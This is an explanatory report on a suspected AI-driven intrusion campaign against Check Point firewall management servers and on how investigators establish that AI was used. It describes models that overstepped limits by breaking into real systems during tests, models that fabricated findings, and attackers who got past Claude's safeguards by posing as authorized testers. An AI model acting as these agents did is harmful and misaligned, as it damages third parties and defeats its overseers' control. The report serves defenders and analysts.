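# The Check Point management server intrusions of 2026 and the suspected use of AI

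## Firewall management servers and GreyNoise's claim

On 23 November 2026 the American security firm GreyNoise reported that one unidentified intruder controlled 24 Check Point Security Management Servers at 22 organizations. A Security Management Server is the central computer from which an organization's administrators set the rules of all their Check Point firewalls. GreyNoise also said it suspected the intruder of using AI agents to find targets, break in and operate the captured servers. It inferred this from the traces the intruder left, and nobody has shown it directly.

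GreyNoise's account is a blog post by Steve Miller, *99 IPs but a C2 ain't one*. Miller calls both the activity and whoever is behind it GT13, short for GreyNoise Threat 13. The label does not refer to a known group.

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions and react to the results. An agentic harness is the software that gives the model those tools, a memory and a task. An ordinary script can also attack hundreds of machines overnight, but it follows the steps its writer gave it, while an agent can read an unexpected error message and try something else. The two can look very similar to someone watching only the machine under attack, which is the main difficulty with GreyNoise's claim.

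### One server, many firewalls

A firewall stands between a network and the outside world and allows or drops traffic according to a list of rules. Check Point, an Israeli company that has sold firewalls since the 1990s, divides the work between two kinds of machine. The gateway is the firewall device itself and enforces the rules. The management server, in Check Point's words, "manages, stores, and distributes the security policy", meaning the full set of rules.

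Administrators log in to the management server through a program called SmartConsole, where they write or change rules, publish the changes so that colleagues can see them, and then install the policy. The server sends the new rules to the gateways only at this last step, and the gateways then start to enforce them. According to Check Point's *R82 Quantum Security Management Administration Guide*, administrators can also use SmartConsole to run scripts on the gateways, back them up and restore them. Other software can also control the server through an interface that Check Point provides for automating routine tasks, so automated activity on a management server is normal in itself.

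The login and a setting called Trusted Clients limit who can get into the management server. Trusted Clients restricts which computers may connect through SmartConsole. An administrator can limit it to a single address or a range of addresses, but Check Point's *Defining Trusted Clients* also gives the option "Any", which admits all hosts. If a server is reachable from the internet and set to "Any", the login is the only barrier, and a flaw in the login would leave the server open.

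A Check Point gateway uses certificates to check that an instruction really comes from its management server. Certificates are small digital files that prove a machine's identity, and the part of the management server that issues them is the internal certificate authority. Check Point's *Secure Internal Communication (SIC)* describes how a new gateway gets its certificate. An administrator enters the same one-time password on the gateway and the management server. The two machines use it to authenticate each other once, the gateway downloads its certificate, and the system deletes the password. From then on, the gateway authenticates with certificates and can communicate with any Check Point machine whose certificate is signed by the same authority.

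That authority, a single component of one computer, also issues the certificates for the encrypted tunnels (VPNs) that join an organization's sites, and certificates that users can log in with.

A hypothetical furniture maker, Larkfield, has a gateway at each of its five sites: a head office, two factories, a warehouse and a data center. An intruder who breaks into the warehouse gateway has a foothold at the warehouse, but the other four gateways still enforce the company's own rules.

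An intruder with administrator's rights on Larkfield's management server, by contrast, can read every firewall rule for all five sites. These rules record which machines exist, what the staff call them and which may connect to which. Larkfield's would show where the payroll system is on the network, which computers run the saws, and which opening in the firewall an outside contractor uses to service them.

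The management server also holds the certificate authority's files, including its secret signing key. If the intruder copies them, the intruder can produce certificates that Larkfield's gateways will accept as genuine. The intruder can also switch protection off, because the function that lets an administrator tighten the rules at five sites at once can also loosen or remove them. The gateways would still be working correctly, enforcing the policy that their management server had sent.

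The security firm Rapid7 describes the danger in much the same way in *CVE-2026-16232* (2026), its analysis of a Check Point flaw. Rapid7 writes that the management server "sits at the top of the trust hierarchy" and that an attacker there could also change administrators' permissions, alter VPN settings and perhaps tamper with logging. Log tampering would hurt Larkfield more than it may seem to, because gateways send their logs to the management server and the intruder would control the machine that holds much of the evidence.

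Even if Larkfield removed the intruder and installed the software fix the same afternoon, someone else would still have the copied key. For an ordinary leak of keys, Check Point tells customers to reset the trust between server and gateway, which revokes the old certificate and sends an updated list of revoked certificates to every gateway. Replacing the certificate authority itself is a bigger job. Check Point's *Certificate Authority* advises customers to consult its support staff first, take backups and schedule a full maintenance window, then re-establish trust with each gateway, which Larkfield would have to do five times. Waiting for the old certificates to expire would not help much, since those between server and gateway last five years by default.

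### How a flaw gets a number and a deadline

A CVE number is the public identifier of a known software flaw. CVE-2026-16232 is a flaw in the SmartConsole login that Check Point disclosed on 22 July 2026. It allowed an outsider with no account to log in to a management server with full administrator rights.

A severity score rates, from 0 to 10, how much harm a flaw could do and how easily. Check Point gave this flaw 9.3, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave it 9.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16232* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 9.3 under the newer version of the scale and 9.8 under the older one. All of these scores count as critical, and different figures in different articles need not mean an error. The score does not measure how many victims there have been.

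CISA added CVE-2026-16232 to the KEV list, its catalog of flaws known to have been exploited, on the day Check Point announced the flaw. It gave federal agencies three days, until 25 July, to fix it.

CVE-2026-16232 was a zero-day, a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has released a fix. Check Point found it in an internal review, then investigated further and discovered that attackers had already exploited it. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-16232* (2026), the attack worked only if the attacker could reach the management server over the internet and the server's owner had left Trusted Clients unrestricted. Larkfield would have been safe from this flaw if it had either blocked internet access to the server or restricted Trusted Clients.

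GreyNoise says it could not determine when or how GT13 first gained access to the servers, and it does not claim that GT13 came in this way.

### What GreyNoise can see

GreyNoise's main instrument is a network of decoys, or honeypots, which it calls the Global Observation Grid. A honeypot is a computer that looks like a real firewall or server but does no real business, so nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to it. GreyNoise (2025) said in a press release that the network had 5,000 sensors in 80 countries, handled half a billion sessions a day and imitated thousands of kinds of device.

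Some of these sensors keep recording after an intruder breaks in. In several weeks of such recordings, GreyNoise mostly found criminals using the captured machine to mine cryptocurrency. A smaller group tried to steal cloud passwords or created hidden accounts for later use. The method is strong on machines that GreyNoise can observe, because its analysts can collect the traffic in and out, the intruder's commands and the files the intruder brings or takes, all almost in real time. An investigator called in by a victim arrives weeks later and works from whatever logs survive.

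The same design has a weakness, because decoys attract people who attack anything they can find. GreyNoise describes the activity it records as "untargeted, widespread, and opportunistic". It compares its work to that of an astronomer who subtracts background noise to reveal the stars, which stand for the targeted attacks that are not in its data. A break-in at a real company's management server would not ordinarily leave a trace on a decoy somewhere else.

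GT13 seems to have come to light through a relay server, a hijacked third-party computer through which an intruder passes traffic and stolen data. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026) reports that the intruder took over a file server in early October, then used it to store command results and extract data from the Check Point servers. Anyone able to watch that server would have seen much of the intruder's activity against all the victims.

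GreyNoise does not say who owned the relay. It may have been one of the firm's own decoys, since GreyNoise says its sensors draw attacks "onto infrastructure we control". It may have belonged to a participant in Project Swarm, a program through which outsiders help extend the sensor network. Or it may have been an organization's real file server, with the data reaching GreyNoise by another route. This last possibility is consistent with the post, which says GreyNoise combines its sensor data with unspecified "additional novel sources and methods".

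The reliability of the evidence depends partly on whether the server was GreyNoise's own decoy or belonged to someone else. A decoy could have recorded everything from the first connection, while a record from someone else's server might start late or have gaps, and its quality would depend on whoever supplied it. In the 2025 press release, GreyNoise said its intelligence came "entirely" from contact between attackers and sensors, and that this made it verifiable. The 2026 post describes a wider range of sources, and outsiders cannot tell which observations came from which source. Security firms commonly keep their sources secret, often for a good reason such as protecting a victim, but readers still have to take some things on trust.

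GreyNoise also missed the original break-ins, because the intruder already controlled the Check Point servers before taking over the relay. At least one bulk task came from infrastructure that the firm could not see. It could see activity only until around 2 November, three weeks before it published, and what the intruder did after that is unknown.

For the question of AI, the most important blind spot is the intruder's own computers. If GT13 used an AI agent, the harness probably ran there or on a rented machine, and the model may have run in a commercial provider's data center. Both could have run without leaving a copy on the relay or a victim's server. The commands that reach a watched machine do not identify who or what wrote them, so GreyNoise's analysts had to infer this from the characteristics of the commands and files.

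Analysts also have to judge from traces whether activity was "hands-on-keyboard", meaning that a person typed it live rather than automating it. GreyNoise uses both this term and "agentic harnesses" in its post without defining either. People in the industry use "agentic" loosely, so a reader cannot be certain how much independence GreyNoise means to attribute to the software.

### Who is selling what

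GreyNoise sells threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and the machines they use, along with lists of addresses for customers to block. It now also offers its recordings of what intruders do after a break-in as a product called Tactics. It markets to governments as well as companies, and its *Faster Detection & Response for the Network Edge* offers armed forces "battlespace awareness". It also has a stake in the subject of AI, since it has published a benchmark of 46 AI models on defensive security tasks. A report that AI agents are taking over firewalls at 22 organizations is good advertising for all of this. That is a reason to look closely at the step from "automated" to "AI", though not to think the report false, because a firm that depends on its data has a lot to lose from inventing some.

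Check Point sells the affected product, so it has an interest in playing down the attacks. Its *Security Advisory* (2026), the July notice about the login flaw, says that the attacks had reached "a handful of customers" and that the problem "only affects a very specific configuration". Both statements may well be accurate, and Check Point is best placed to know because it can ask its customers. But the official databases add less support than they appear to. The American entry says the flaw affected "a very small number of customers", and the Spanish one repeats the phrase, but the American record shows that its text came from Check Point. Similarly, The Hacker News took its account of GT13 from GreyNoise.

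## How AI use was established in earlier intrusions, 2025 to September 2026

Suppose an intruder uses a language model to help break into Larkfield, the furniture maker. Investigators who later want to show that a model was involved can look in three places. The company that runs the model may have a record of every request the intruder sent and every answer. The intruder's own computer, or a rented one, may hold the prompts, the agent's working notes and the programs it wrote. Larkfield's server, or a relay server, will have traces of what the intruder did there, such as command times and copies of scripts.

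The provider's records are the best evidence that someone used a model, because they contain the model's output. Files from the intruder's machine are nearly as good when they include the prompts, but they are often incomplete, and investigators usually get them only when an intruder makes a mistake. Traces are the weakest evidence, because investigators have to infer AI use from speed, style or strange errors, as GreyNoise does with GT13.

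The model's role also matters. It may have written the intruder's programs beforehand, drawn up a plan that a person carried out by hand, or run as an agent that issued the commands itself. A script with many features typical of model-written code shows that a model wrote it, but someone else may have run it.

### Records held by the model's provider

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, noticed that someone was using Claude to break into organizations. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" and attributed the operation to a Chinese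 state-sponsored group.

The intruders ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, inside their own framework, which divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually. They also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defenses. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, with 5 to 20 minutes of human involvement.

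Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work but does not explain exactly what it counted. In the two sequences above, the person's share of the time is between 1 and 14 percent, so the estimate is probably not based on hours alone.

The main argument for autonomy is speed. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, and Anthropic writes that this tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". This is a good argument for Anthropic, which already knew that the requests were going to Claude and only had to rule out a person typing them. It would be much weaker for almost anyone else. An observer on a victim's network would also have to rule out an ordinary program, which can easily manage several operations per second. Anthropic also saw that a great deal of data went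 into the model and comparatively little text came out, which suggests that Claude was analyzing stolen material and not explaining things to a human reader. An outside observer could not have made this second argument.

According to Anthropic, Claude also "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the intruders had to check its results. In November 2025 Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes are also useful to investigators as evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script cannot make up a password and report that it works.

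Critics soon attacked the report for what it left out. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne pointed to its lack of indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses or file fingerprints that let other organizations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. The technology news site The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders none. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticized the lack of transparency and, as CyberScoop reported, thought existing means could already achieve what the report described.

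Others doubted that the attack was autonomous. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the whole thing "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who did not believe the attackers could get models to do what nobody else can.

These objections seriously weaken the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which outsiders have to take on trust. They are much weaker against the claim that the intruders used Claude, since Anthropic could see that in its own logs. Anthropic also had commercial reasons both for and against telling this story. Saying that Claude did the work of a team of hackers in effect advertises the model, but it also means admitting that Claude's safeguards failed.

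The more serious limit on provider records is that each provider sees only its own customers' activity. Anthropic says it has visibility only into Claude, so its logs would not show an intruder using a competitor's model or running a downloaded model on a private machine. A provider can therefore confirm that an intruder used AI but cannot rule it out.

### Files recovered from the intruder's machines

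Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The records came from machines running Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's equivalent), Cursor and Gemini.

The research firm OpenAnalysis investigated a case with even better evidence, which left little to infer about the use of AI. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that investigators recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a hijacked server that the attacker had used as a staging post. The sessions detailed break-ins at 14 or more companies. Claude had done most of the operational work and Codex a smaller part. The logs included the attacker's instructions in ordinary language, worded to look like authorized security testing.

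Usually there is less evidence of AI use. Amazon's case, like GT13's, involves firewalls, though of another make. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an intruder who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon saw no sign that the intruder had exploited a software flaw. The firewalls had management pages open to the internet and weak passwords, with no second login step.

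Amazon's investigators found the intruder's tools and working files on publicly accessible machines. The files included attack plans that Amazon identifies as AI-generated, with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. They also included victims' firewall configurations and the source code of the intruder's programs. Amazon concludes that the intruder used at least two commercial AI providers, which it does not name. The intruder once gave one of these services the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get further in.

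The code also had comments that merely repeated the names of the functions next to them, and its author had put more effort into formatting than into making the program work reliably. This would be weak evidence of AI use on its own, since plenty of people write code like that, but it is stronger alongside a folder of AI-written plans.

Amazon found a person using AI to plan intrusions and write code. When a victim's systems differed from the plan, the intruder could not fix the failed attempt or think of another approach, and moved on to an easier target. In their notes, the intruder admitted that one victim's key systems were "well-protected". An AI agent running the intrusion might have tried something else, but Amazon does not describe one. Amazon infers that a single person or very small group, with low to medium skill, produced tools that would normally suggest a well-funded team. That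 seems plausible, but the published account does not include the files, so outsiders cannot check how Amazon distinguished the AI-written plans from the rest.

The PaperCut case is the closest in time to GT13, and GreyNoise reported on it too. PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 it published an advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider take over a print server. GreyNoise had been tracking one intruder's server since early July. On 31 August the intruder, probably a Russian speaker, began targeting PaperCut's software. GreyNoise's timeline begins at 14:44 (UTC) with a new, empty workspace. The intruder had control of a victim's server in Australia at 18:39 and was a domain administrator there by 21:00, which in practice means control over the organization's Windows accounts and computers.

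The main campaign started the next morning and reached 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. GreyNoise counts at least 440 captured PaperCut systems at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. The intruder became domain administrator at only 12 of these organizations. At one, an American high school, this took seven minutes from first access.

GreyNoise attributes this to hundreds of AI agents that ran in Codex, OpenAI's agentic harness, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of OpenAI's own. (Harnesses like Codex can work with other companies' models.) GreyNoise's summary of the case states this as a finding without laying out the proof, but the timeline includes details that would be hard to know without seeing inside the intruder's workspace. For example, at 16:04 on the first day, the software stopped to ask the intruder for permission to continue.

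The security firm Blackpoint published the evidence. The firm had stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced its source to the same machine GreyNoise was tracking, where it found a folder that anyone on the internet could open. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the contents, which included research on the flaws, successive versions of the attack tools, lists of targets, results and dated progress notes.

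The notes revealed the use of AI. Several are written from the point of view of an assistant working for somebody else. One from 31 August describes "building the material dump requested by user", and a later one records that a long scan had been "interrupted by user" and then lists the improvements to make next. People who keep notes on their own work do not normally call themselves "user". An agent has a good reason to keep such notes, because a model starts each session without memory of the last one unless the harness supplies it. Blackpoint also found that the intruder's wider set-up included two programs made for AI agents, one that gives them a lasting memory and one that coordinates their work.

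Blackpoint relies heavily on how the project developed. For example, after the tools failed on 291 targets, a file in the folder grouped the failures by cause, and later versions of the code dealt with particular causes. This is consistent with an AI agent's work, but a conscientious human programmer would do the same, so the wording of the notes seems to be better evidence of AI use.

Blackpoint and GreyNoise do not quite agree on how much the AI did. Blackpoint writes that the program that attacked up to 200 targets at once was "deterministic automation", meaning ordinary software that follows fixed rules, as were the tools that filtered targets and retried failures. It believes the AI contributed to the work around that software, such as understanding why a run had failed, changing the code and deciding what to try next. It says the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation"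 and that the files do not identify the model behind every change. GreyNoise described more autonomy in a statement to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, saying that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions".

Both accounts could be largely right, since an agent can write an ordinary program and then start it. But the difference affects how to interpret the most striking figure in the case, the 11 organizations breached in 26 seconds. A conventional program working on 200 targets at a time could have done that without calling an AI model. The speed alone would not have given investigators a good reason to bring up AI.

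The same goes for the intruder's failure to avoid certain countries. The intruder had a list of 28 countries to leave alone, starting with Russia and China, yet 20 of the 440 captured systems GreyNoise counted were in listed countries, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise treats this as agents straying from their instructions, but says it does not know why they did. Other explanations are possible. The intruder used a downloaded database to match addresses to countries, and such databases contain errors. Blackpoint also found that the exclusions changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction to the project again excluded Brazil and South Africa.

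The Blackpoint and GreyNoise reports are not fully independent, because both firms were looking at the same server. Two firms are less likely than one to misread the files, but if the files were misleading, both could be wrong.

Combining recovered files with a provider's records gives better corroboration. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did this in July 2026 for an intruder it believes to be based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. According to Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026), the intruder gave a single command through the messaging app Telegram, and an agent with a DeepSeek model then did everything from research to attack without further human input. The intruder had tried Claude Code and Codex first and kept them for minor tasks. OpenAI's account records matched part of what the recovered files showed. Unit 42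 recovered no Codex chat logs, so without OpenAI's help it would have known less about what Codex had done.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intruder who broke into an organization's cloud systems and then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, traced the theft to those components. A victim's own systems can therefore sometimes lead investigators to the agents' components as well as traces of their use, but only if the intruder is careless enough to assemble the agents after breaking in.

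### Traces on victims and relays

When investigators have neither the provider's logs nor the intruder's files, they have to ask how likely each trace would be if no AI had been involved. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026), of the cloud security firm Sysdig, had to do this for a break-in on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working login credentials in publicly readable storage, used them to enter an organization's Amazon cloud account, and obtained administrator rights eight minutes later.

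Brucato and Clark suspected a language model because of the intruder's speed and because the code had explanatory comments (in Serbian) and unusually thorough error handling. Together, they say, this "strongly suggests LLM generation". But they could only see when the code arrived, and the intruder may have prepared most of it beforehand. The final version contained the name of one of the victim's administrators, so a person or a model edited it during the break-in, but a person could have made that change in a few seconds.

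The intruder tried to enter cloud accounts that did not belong to the victim, including two whose numbers were digits in ascending or descending order. Brucato and Clark call this consistent with AI hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. That is possible, but Amazon's documentation uses the ascending number as a placeholder in its examples, so a person who copied an example without replacing the number would have tried the same account.

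One of the intruder's scripts also tried to download training software from a public code collection that supposedly belonged to Anthropic, but no such collection exists. This is probably the best evidence of AI use in the case, because language models quite often write out the full address of something they have never seen, and people rarely do.

Finally, the intruder had named one login session after Claude. This doesn't prove that the intruder used Claude to carry out the intrusion, because intruders can choose any session name. The intruder was also using the victim's account to run AI models, including several Claude models, so the name may refer to that stolen access.

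Together, the signs make it likely that a model wrote at least some of the code. Brucato and Clark also suggest that the intruder used AI to make decisions during the attack, but they have little evidence for this besides its speed. Their wording is mostly careful ("suggest", "potential evidence"), though they call the intrusion "AI-assisted" without qualification in the title of their article.

Google has drawn a firmer conclusion from similar evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes a script that criminals planned to use to bypass the second login step of a popular administration tool. The script exploited a zero-day flaw, and Google says it may have prevented the attack by finding the script first. Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the attack, because the script had textbook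 formatting, an abundance of explanatory notes and a made-up severity score. The score is telling because an unannounced flaw has no official score, and a criminal has little use for a made-up one.

Google does not believe the model was its own Gemini, and it does not say which model was used. Its confidence is about how the script was created, and it leaves open whether an agent would have carried out the attack.

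Coding style is probably becoming weaker evidence. Axios reports that hackers of all skill levels now develop attacks with the help of AI, so a script that looks model-written does little to distinguish one intruder from another. To show that an agent was operating live, investigators would need other evidence, such as sensible and varied reactions to unexpected errors, made within seconds and sustained over many hours, because a prepared script could not produce those reactions and a person could not keep up the pace.

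### Whether AI can do such work

AI agents can break into real organizations without a person directing each step. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its own models did so during security tests. Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's models were instructed to solve a practice exercise and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left a connection open. The safeguards that normally block such behavior were off. In each run, a single copy of Claude actively worked for about 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package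 that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Establishing that AI carried out a given intrusion still requires evidence from that intrusion.

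## Flaws in Check Point management servers, July to September 2026, and the unknown way in

Between 22 July and 22 September 2026, Check Point announced six flaws, each of which could let an outsider with no account take over a Security Management Server. Attackers had exploited at least two of them before a fix existed. In October, GreyNoise saw GT13 use one of those two, the SmartConsole login flaw CVE-2026-16232, at an organization it already had access to. How GT13 first got into that organization, or any other, is still unknown.

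| Flaw | Announced | Severity | What an outsider could do | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-16232 | 22 July | 9.3 (CISA: 9.1) | Log in as a full administrator | Yes, before the fix |
| CVE-2026-62144 | 22 July | 9.3 (CISA: 9.1) | Run administrative commands on the server and perhaps on its gateways | None known to Check Point |
| CVE-2026-18574 | 3 August | 9.3 | Run any command on the server | None known to Check Point |
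| CVE-2026-85103 | 9 September | 9.8 | Run code on the server or a gateway | None known when announced |
| CVE-2026-91843 | 16 September | 9.8 | Run code on the server with the highest privileges | None known when announced |
| CVE-2026-93616 | 22 September | 9.8 | Run scripts on the server | Yes, on 23 July, before the fix |

### The login flaw and its twin, 22 July

Check Point found CVE-2026-16232 in an internal review that it calls BLAST, and released the fix as part of its "Frontier AI Readiness Program". It does not say whether AI found the flaw. According to Lutra Security's *Authentication Bypass in the SmartConsole Login Process Using an Application Token* (2026), the CVE number dates from 19 July, so Check Point probably knew of the flaw at least three days before disclosing it. Check Point's advisory says that programs like BLAST exist "to find and close gaps before they become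 real risks", but this fix came too late for some customers.

Check Point said it had notified all of the "handful of customers" affected, but it could only have notified the victims it knew about. It also published six network addresses that the attackers had used, so that other customers could search their logs for them. But according to Rapid7, Check Point warned that a server could have been attacked even if none of the six appeared in the logs.

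Check Point released the fix in a jumbo hotfix, its term for a large bundle of repairs, for the three software versions it still supported. Customers whose management server runs in Check Point's own cloud service were already protected. Rapid7 lists seven older versions for which Check Point specified no fix. Customers running them could block access to the server from the internet or restrict Trusted Clients, but the faulty code would remain until they upgraded.

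Even on a supported version, it was not entirely clear which build was safe. For R82, Rapid7 lists build 118 as the first with the fix. The US database entry published by NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists build 118 as still affected, using text from Check Point. The two sources also differ by one build for the other two supported versions. This may just be an error in one of the lists.

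Besides meeting CISA's three-day deadline, federal agencies had to investigate whether attackers had already broken in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Check Point flaw to take over firewall management (CVE-2026-16232)* (2026).

Public exploit code followed within about a week. Rapid7 published a technical analysis on 28 July, along with a program for testing whether a server was still vulnerable, so intruders who used the flaw in August or later didn't have to find it or work out how to exploit it themselves. By late November, there were also a module for a widely used security-testing toolkit and three other public versions of the exploit, according to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026).

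Somebody seems to have known about the flaw much earlier. Xavier Bellekens, who runs the honeypot company Lupovis, told Help Net Security that its decoys had recorded matching attempts on 29 April, twelve weeks before Check Point's announcement. Lupovis identified them in hindsight by comparing its recordings with what researchers had since published. Bellekens calls the requests exploitation attempts rather than ordinary scanning because whoever sent them tried to make the vulnerable function work, not just check that it was there. That distinction is fair, but an attempt on a decoy doesn't show that anyone had succeeded against a real company by then.

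Lupovis also could not tell whether the April attempts were aimed at CVE-2026-16232 or CVE-2026-62144, two flaws that Check Point announced on the same day. The second let an outsider run administrative commands without logging in. Check Point said it had seen no exploitation of the second flaw. That could be true even if the April attempts were aimed at it, because Lupovis saw them on its own decoys and Check Point was talking about its customers.

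CVE-2026-16232 worked only if the owner had both left the server exposed and left Trusted Clients unrestricted. For CVE-2026-62144, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62144* (2026) gives the conditions as no firewall protection "or" unrestricted Trusted Clients, which, read literally, means either one was enough. If Larkfield, the furniture maker, had restricted Trusted Clients but left its server open to the internet, it would have been safe from the first flaw but possibly not from the second.

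### Four more flaws by late September

On 3 August Check Point announced CVE-2026-18574, another flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the management server without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18574* (2026) repeats Check Point's statement that the company found the flaw itself and had no indication of attacks. The July hotfix did not fix this flaw. According to Secure ISS's *Check Point Management Authentication Bypass* (2026), R82 was affected up to build 121, three builds after the one at issue in the July dispute.

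CVE-2026-85103, announced on 9 September, was a fault in how Check Point's products read VPN certificates. *Critical Vulnerabilities in Check Point Products* (2026), by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, says that it affected both gateways and management servers in set-ups that use VPNs. According to The Hacker News' *Check Point* page, the company said only that an attack would work "under specific conditions", without describing them. Check Point had no sign that the flaw had been exploited. A related flaw, announced the same day, affected only the gateways, and attackers began trying to exploit it three days later.

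CVE-2026-91843, a flaw in the part of the management server that handles logins, followed a week later. Check Point told The Hacker News that an attacker could reach the faulty code only through the Trusted Clients setting, so a tight list of permitted computers would again have helped. Check Point had no indication of attacks using this flaw either.

CVE-2026-93616 is the second most important flaw for GT13, after the login flaw. It let anyone who could reach the management server's web service run scripts on the server without logging in. Check Point released the fix on 22 September, but The Hacker News' *Check Point Warns of Management Server Zero-Day Exploited in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers had used the flaw on 23 July, in what Check Point called a handful of targeted attacks. The company did not name the victims or the attackers, or say what the attackers did once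 inside.

Installing the July hotfix on the day it came out would not have protected Larkfield from a different flaw in the same kind of server, which attackers were exploiting the next day and which had no fix for two months. The fixes of 9 and 16 September did not correct that flaw. It's unclear whether restricting access would have protected the company, because Check Point's advisory does not say what network access an attacker needed.

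No published evidence connects the two sets of attacks. Their timing suggests a link, because an intruder who lost the use of the login flaw on 22 July might well have turned to another flaw the next morning, but this is speculation.

CISA added CVE-2026-93616 to the KEV list on the day of the fix, according to an updated warning from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026). Check Point scored the flaw 9.8, which counts as critical, but labeled its advisory "high", one level lower, according to Security NEXT's *Check Point製品の管理サーバに深刻な脆弱性* (2026).

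Interest in the flaw later became much broader. CrowdSec's *Check Point Management Server Takeover (CVE-2026-93616)* (2026), published on 16 November, counts 956 network addresses that had sent matching requests since 21 October. A request does not show that the sender broke in. One person can use many addresses, as GT13 did, and some senders may have been researchers looking for vulnerable servers.

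### What GreyNoise and Check Point say about the way in

GreyNoise could not establish how GT13 got in. ThreatRoundup reports that Check Point told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers used CVE-2026-16232. ThreatRoundup paraphrases the statement rather than quoting it, and does not say whether the flaw gave GT13 its first access, when GT13 used it, or on how many of the 24 servers. It still describes the original breach as unknown.

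Both companies can be right. At 07:22 UTC on 20 October, GT13 began setting up the relay server to receive files. The first stolen file to arrive held data from a compromised management server at an organization that GreyNoise calls Victim A. GreyNoise first saw GT13 use CVE-2026-16232 there at 13:54, more than six hours after the setup began. GT13 was therefore inside before GreyNoise saw it use the flaw. The later use shows that the flaw could be exploited there, but GT13 may have first got in another way.

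It's also unclear how much Check Point's statement adds, because ThreatRoundup's paraphrase doesn't show what the statement was based on. ThreatRoundup attributes to Check Point the detail that GT13's program was adapted from the public toolkit module. GreyNoise had already published that detail, qualified with "purportedly", so Check Point may have been summarizing GreyNoise's report. If Check Point had instead examined the victims' logs, its statement would be much better evidence about the first break-in than anything GreyNoise could see from the relay.

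A third account is probably mistaken. Jones (2026), in *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers*, writes that the intruder gained access by exploiting critical flaws in products from Citrix and Ivanti, two makers of remote-access equipment. GreyNoise reports that GT13 probed those products from within Victim A's network, when it already controlled a management server. The Hacker News also places these attempts after the compromise. Jones may have had extra information from GreyNoise, but it seems more likely that he or she confused two stages of the intrusion.

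### How likely the login flaw is

There is a decent circumstantial case that GT13 first got in through CVE-2026-16232, at least at Victim A. On 20 October, 90 days after the fix, GT13 used the flaw to run more than 100 tasks on the organization's management servers, so at least some of them did not have the July hotfix. If one of those unpatched servers was also reachable from the internet with Trusted Clients unrestricted, anyone with the public exploit code could have broken in at any time since the end of July. GT13 had such code. It could have got in another way and used the flaw later, but the simplest explanation is that it kept using the flaw that first gave it access.

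The case is much weaker for the other 21 organizations. GreyNoise did not describe GT13 using the flaw on their servers. It saw the results of one bulk task, which GT13 had sent from somewhere GreyNoise couldn't see. The victims were spread over 17 countries and many industries, and GreyNoise found little they had in common except the product. This suggests that GT13 took whatever vulnerable Check Point servers it could find. A flaw in the product would explain that well, but the pattern doesn't show which flaw it was.

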